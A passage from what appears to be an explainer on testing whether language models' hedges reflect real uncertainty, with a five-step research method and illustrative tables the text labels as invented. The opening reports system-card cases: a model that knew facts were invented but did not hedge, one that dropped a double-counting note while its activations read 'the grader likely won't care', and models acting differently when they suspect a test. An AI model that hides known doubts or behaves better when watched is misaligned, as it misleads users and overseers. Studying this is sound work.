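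The model expressed doubt in its reasoning but left it out of the answer, where a reader could have used it, which is the opposite of a performed hedge. Most of the examples involved mathematics, and all came from training tasks, which may not resemble ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model, it found replies that seriously misrepresented how the model had reached its answer in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

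Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model didn't express in its reasoning or its answer, using a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short descriptions. In transcripts that Anthropic's monitors had already flagged, the descriptions suggested that the model represented invented facts as inventions while writing them. If so, the model had an internal signal that could have triggered a hedge, but it didn't hedge. The transcripts came mostly from an early version of the model, and the descriptions could be wrong because a model generates them.

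In one of these transcripts, Opus 5 was checking expenses and found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "the grader likely won't care", although the task mentioned no grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

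The transcript suggests that whether a model includes a caveat can depend on whether it expects anyone to check for one. This problem affects every figure in a system card, because models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced that suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

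Outsiders can check little in these reports. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal records. Mythos 5 flagged the draft as understating measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them, and Anthropic revised the text. Mythos 5 is also an Anthropic model, and the published card doesn't give those measurements.

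## How to test whether a displayed virtue does any work

A system card rarely gives enough information to tell whether a model's hedges are functional. A researcher can test this with a five-step procedure that combines methods from the earlier experiments. The steps cover the four questions raised at the start: whether hedges track error, depend on an internal signal, affect what happens next and hold up under new conditions. With small changes, the same steps apply to caveats, admissions of error and reconsiderations.

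### Step 1: Compare the hedges with what the question alone predicts

The researcher gives the model a few hundred questions with known answers, then marks which replies are wrong and which contain a hedge. She trains a simple classifier to predict the errors from each question's topic and form, and tests it on questions it wasn't trained on. The hedges pass the test if adding them as an input improves the classifier's predictions.

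The baseline can be surprisingly strong. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to store many facts, to predict from the questions alone whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Its AUROC on six question sets ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. The highest value came from ParaRel, where Llama got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others. When the training and test questions came from different subjects, the AUROC on ParaRel fell to 0.58.

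A probe on Llama's own activations had an AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel, only 0.06 above the question-only baseline. With separate subjects, the probe fell to 0.70, but its lead over the baseline grew to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the part of the score that comes from the model's self-awareness. The subtraction is rough because AUROCs aren't additive, so it is better to test whether adding the hedges to the baseline improves it.

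A question can also be hard for reasons that a small classifier misses, such as the obscurity of a treaty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) scores a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, then compares right and wrong answers only among questions with the same score. If hedges are still more common in wrong answers, difficulty shared across models probably isn't the whole explanation.

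In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted each model's errors from its own activations and from those of other models. On the full question sets, the other models' activations usually worked about as well. Pairs of models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a signal about one model's errors also predicted the other's. On questions that only one of the two got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. A researcher should therefore report these questions separately, because agreement between models can hide the information a model has about its own errors.

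Asking for confidence can also distort the measurement. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and computed its probability after different prompts. Across five models and four question sets, this probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after a prompt that asked for a guess and its probability. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, better than the first figure and worse than the second. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess, and the request for a probability added little. The answers had also come from the confidence prompt, which may be why their probabilities were more informative after that prompt.

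The simplest remedy is to score the wording of answers to the bare question, as Tao and colleagues did for unprompted hedges. If the study also needs a stated number, the researcher can ask for it afterwards in a separate copy of the conversation. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* adds the useful check of keeping the answers fixed and asking for the number again with two prompts that mean the same thing.

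### Step 2: Change the internal signal

The second step is to change the model's internal confidence while keeping the question and answer the same, then check whether the hedging changes too. A probe alone isn't enough, because activations may contain leftover information that the model never uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) instead removes the information and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

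Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two approaches on a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They broke the activations into features and ranked them by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. On statements not used to choose the features, removing the shared ones flipped 12% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 8.5%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference between 12% and 8.5% is modest, and the study covers one model and one task, but a high weight in the probe was a poor guide to what the model used.

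To study hedging, the researcher should derive the confidence direction from answers that contain no hedges. She can average the activations for unhedged answers that repeated samples support, then subtract the average for unhedged answers that repeated samples contradict. If the contradicted answers contained more hedges, the direction might control wording, and changing the hedges with it would not show whether they depend on confidence. She then steers the model toward higher and lower confidence at several strengths and compares the effect with that of a random direction of the same size. The hedges pass the test if they become more common as confidence falls and less common as it rises, while the answer stays the same.

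Steering can also produce the expected result through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, which can switch on such pathways. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this in their study of stated confidence and found that their interventions moved activations no further than they usually vary between questions.

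Checking that an intervention keeps activations close to natural ones is reassuring but not sufficient. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four models, designed to stay inactive on all the test prompts, so they could identify which interventions succeeded only because of a hidden pathway. On one of their two tasks, distance to the nearest natural activations identified these interventions worse than chance (AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46), because they often kept activations closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

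Liu and Chen propose repeating the intervention while holding each unit in later layers within the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same output. If a steered hedge disappears under this restriction, the steering probably relied on unnatural activity. The test had AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their usual range. When only the combination of units was unusual, its AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, and refined versions helped in only some cases.

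In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the researchers had optimized an intervention to succeed without the direction that normally carries the information. Researchers can reduce this risk by steering weakly, swapping activations between real questions, and not optimizing a direction to produce hedges. A result that holds for both steering and swapping is more convincing than a result from either alone.

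### Step 3: Remove or insert the words

The third step needs a task that continues after the hedge, such as the visa form. The researcher deletes "I'm not certain, but" from the model's draft, lets the model continue, and checks whether it becomes less likely to look up the treaty date. She also inserts the phrase into drafts that lack it. As a control, she makes the same edits with a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "As you asked,".

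Yu and colleagues compared masking reconsideration markers with masking control words of similar frequency. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, masking the markers raised their 7B model's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.0%. Masking the control words raised it to 64.9%, about half the gain. Without the control, the researchers might have credited the whole gain to removing the markers. On MMLU-Pro, masking the markers added 2.8 points and masking the control words added only 0.7.

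Another weakness of blocking words during generation is that the model can express the same thing differently. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that other words can still start a reflection after the researchers suppress "wait", and checks also appeared without markers in the earlier marker experiments. Blocking more words isn't a good solution, since the list Wang and colleagues used for NoWait already includes ordinary words such as "but", "now" and "any".

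In a better test, the researcher lets the model write normally, deletes the whole sentence that expresses doubt, and has the model continue from that point. A judge should then mark whether the model repeats the calculation or consults a source in the new text, whatever words it uses. If the model writes the doubt again, the researcher should count that case separately, because the edit didn't remove the doubt.

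*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that inserting a single "wait" into a model's reasoning made later uses of the word about 100 times more probable. The trace may therefore look much more thoughtful without containing any more checks. The researcher should insert the word into both correct and incorrect reasoning, and measure whether the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones.

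A hedge meant for a person may affect what the reader does next. To test this part of the definition, researchers can show people the same answer with and without the hedge and record which answers they look up.

### Step 4: Offer real choices

A model that hedges because it is unsure should also act differently when it has a choice. The uncertainty survey by Liang and colleagues lists several possible actions, including abstaining, asking for clarification and reviewing the reasoning. Another option is to offer the model a bet on its answer, using the penalty rule described earlier for benchmarks, with 1 point for a right answer and a stated penalty for a wrong one. The model should accept a 1-point penalty if its confidence is above 50%, a 3-point penalty if it is above 75%, and a 9-point penalty if it is above 90%. Offering several penalties gives an estimate of the model's confidence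 without asking it for a number. The hedges pass this test if the model declines most bets on hedged answers, and declines them more often than bets on unhedged answers about the same topic.

The hedge and the choice might agree only because the model has just read its own hedge. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that the link between self-reports and behaviour depends on whether both come from the same context. The researcher should offer the choice in a new conversation without the earlier answer. If the hedges predict choices there too, the model can't merely be staying consistent with its earlier text. If they predict choices only within the same conversation, they may still be useful as notes for the model to read, which the third step can test.

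The offer can also make the model more cautious, especially if the prompt recommends abstaining. Neutral wording helps, as does comparing which answers the model declines instead of how many. Other models again provide a baseline. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' combined answers often predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own description of itself. If another model's hedges predict the model's choices as well as its own hedges do, the agreement between its hedges and choices may come from the questions. A researcher with access to activations can also steer the model's confidence and see whether its choices change, as in the earlier experiment on abstaining.

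### Step 5: Change the audience, the reward and the subject

The last step repeats the first under new conditions. The researcher might tell the model that its reader is an expert or an impatient customer, say that the grader deducts points for hedges or for confident errors, and switch the questions from history to law. The model can reasonably hedge more for some readers than for others, but the researcher checks whether it still hedges mainly on the answers it gets wrong.

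The odds ratio is a useful measure. It is the odds that the model hedges on a wrong answer divided by the odds that it hedges on a right one. The ratio stays the same when something multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor for every answer, as the fixed bonus described earlier does. A nervous user might therefore make the model hedge far more often without changing the ratio. If the ratio falls to 1, hedging is no longer linked to error.

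The test subjects need to be different enough from the training subjects. To check this, Yax and colleagues measured how far each test question was from its 100 nearest training questions. Outsiders don't know what a commercial model has trained on, but they can write questions about events after its release. They should also include questions on which the model makes consistent errors, which are the hardest for it to flag.

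A model that recognizes a test may hedge more carefully than it does with ordinary users. Researchers can put the questions inside realistic requests, or use real conversations whose facts someone has since checked. They can also compare transcripts in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. These methods don't remove the problem, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. When results from tests and real use disagree, those from real use should count for more.

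### Two models that hedge equally often

An earlier example described a model, here called the topic model, that hedged on 40% of its medical answers and 5% of its history answers, whether they were right or wrong. Suppose the selective model answers the same 200 questions, makes as many errors in each subject, and also hedges 45 answers. All the figures are invented.

| Subject | Answers | Hedged by the selective model | Hedged by the topic model |
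|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50 wrong | 25 | 20 |
| Medicine | 50 right | 5 | 20 |
| History | 20 wrong | 11 | 1 |
| History | 80 right | 4 | 4 |

A baseline that predicts wrong answers only by treating medical answers as riskier than history answers has an AUROC of 0.66. Adding the topic model's hedges doesn't improve it, because half of that model's medical answers and a fifth of its history answers are wrong with or without a hedge. The selective model's medical answers are wrong 83% of the time with a hedge and 36% without one, and its history answers are wrong 73% and 11% of the time, respectively. Adding the selective model's hedges to the baseline raises the AUROC to 0.81.

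The other four steps might give these results.

| Test | Selective model | Topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: new hedges on 155 plain answers after lowering confidence | 62 | 8 |
| New hedges after steering in a random direction | 8 | 7 |
| Step 3: lookups for the 45 hedged answers | 34 | 12 |
| Lookups after deleting the hedge | 15 | 12 |
| Lookups after deleting a neutral phrase | 33 | 11 |
| Step 4: hedged answers among 40 abstentions | 27 | 11 |
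| Number expected from the subject alone | 10 | 11 |
| Step 5: AUROC of hedges on law questions, for a reader who dislikes them | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The selective model passes every step and the topic model fails them all, although both hedge equally often and an individual hedge may read the same in either. Deleting the hedge cuts the selective model's lookups from 34 to 15, so the written words affect what it does.

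The differences here are large enough to detect with 200 questions. But if a model hedged 24 of its 50 wrong medical answers and 20 of its 50 right ones, the gap would be 8 percentage points with a standard error of about 10. A researcher would need many more questions to tell that model from the topic model.

### What a user can test without access to the internals

A user with only a chat window can run the first, fourth and fifth steps, using other chatbots' answers to estimate how hard each question is. The user can also run part of the third step by pasting an edited answer into a new conversation. Models tend to give less weight to an answer when it comes from the user, so the user should paste in the unedited answer and the control version too. Some programming interfaces avoid this problem by accepting edited text in the assistant's turn.

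The second step requires access to the activations, so only the developer or someone with an open-weight model can run it. Without this step, a user can show that hedges are useful on certain kinds of question, but not that they depend on an internal signal, because a precise enough habit, such as hedging on rare names, might pass all the other steps.

### From results to a verdict

Results will often be mixed. Hedges that pass the first two steps but don't affect the model's later behaviour are still functional if readers use them. If the hedges track error but don't respond to the internal signal, the most likely explanation is a habit that the question-only baseline was too simple to detect. The table gives the typical pattern for each verdict. "Topic habit" means any rule based on the question's features.

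| Verdict | Step 1: error | Step 2: internal signal | Step 3: editing the words | Step 4: choices | Step 5: new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Hedges improve the baseline | Hedging changes with confidence | Changes what the model or reader does | Caution falls mainly on hedged answers | Hedges still track error |
| Real signal, poorly expressed | Hedges add little | Steering changes choices more than wording | Little effect | Choices track error better than hedges do | Choices keep tracking error better than hedges |
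| Topic habit | Hedges beat chance but add little to a good baseline | No more effect than a random direction | May or may not have an effect | Choices match hedges only as far as the question predicts | The link fails where the habit misleads |
| Pure style | Hedges are no better than chance | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a control edit | Choices are unrelated to hedges | Hedging follows tone or reward, not error |
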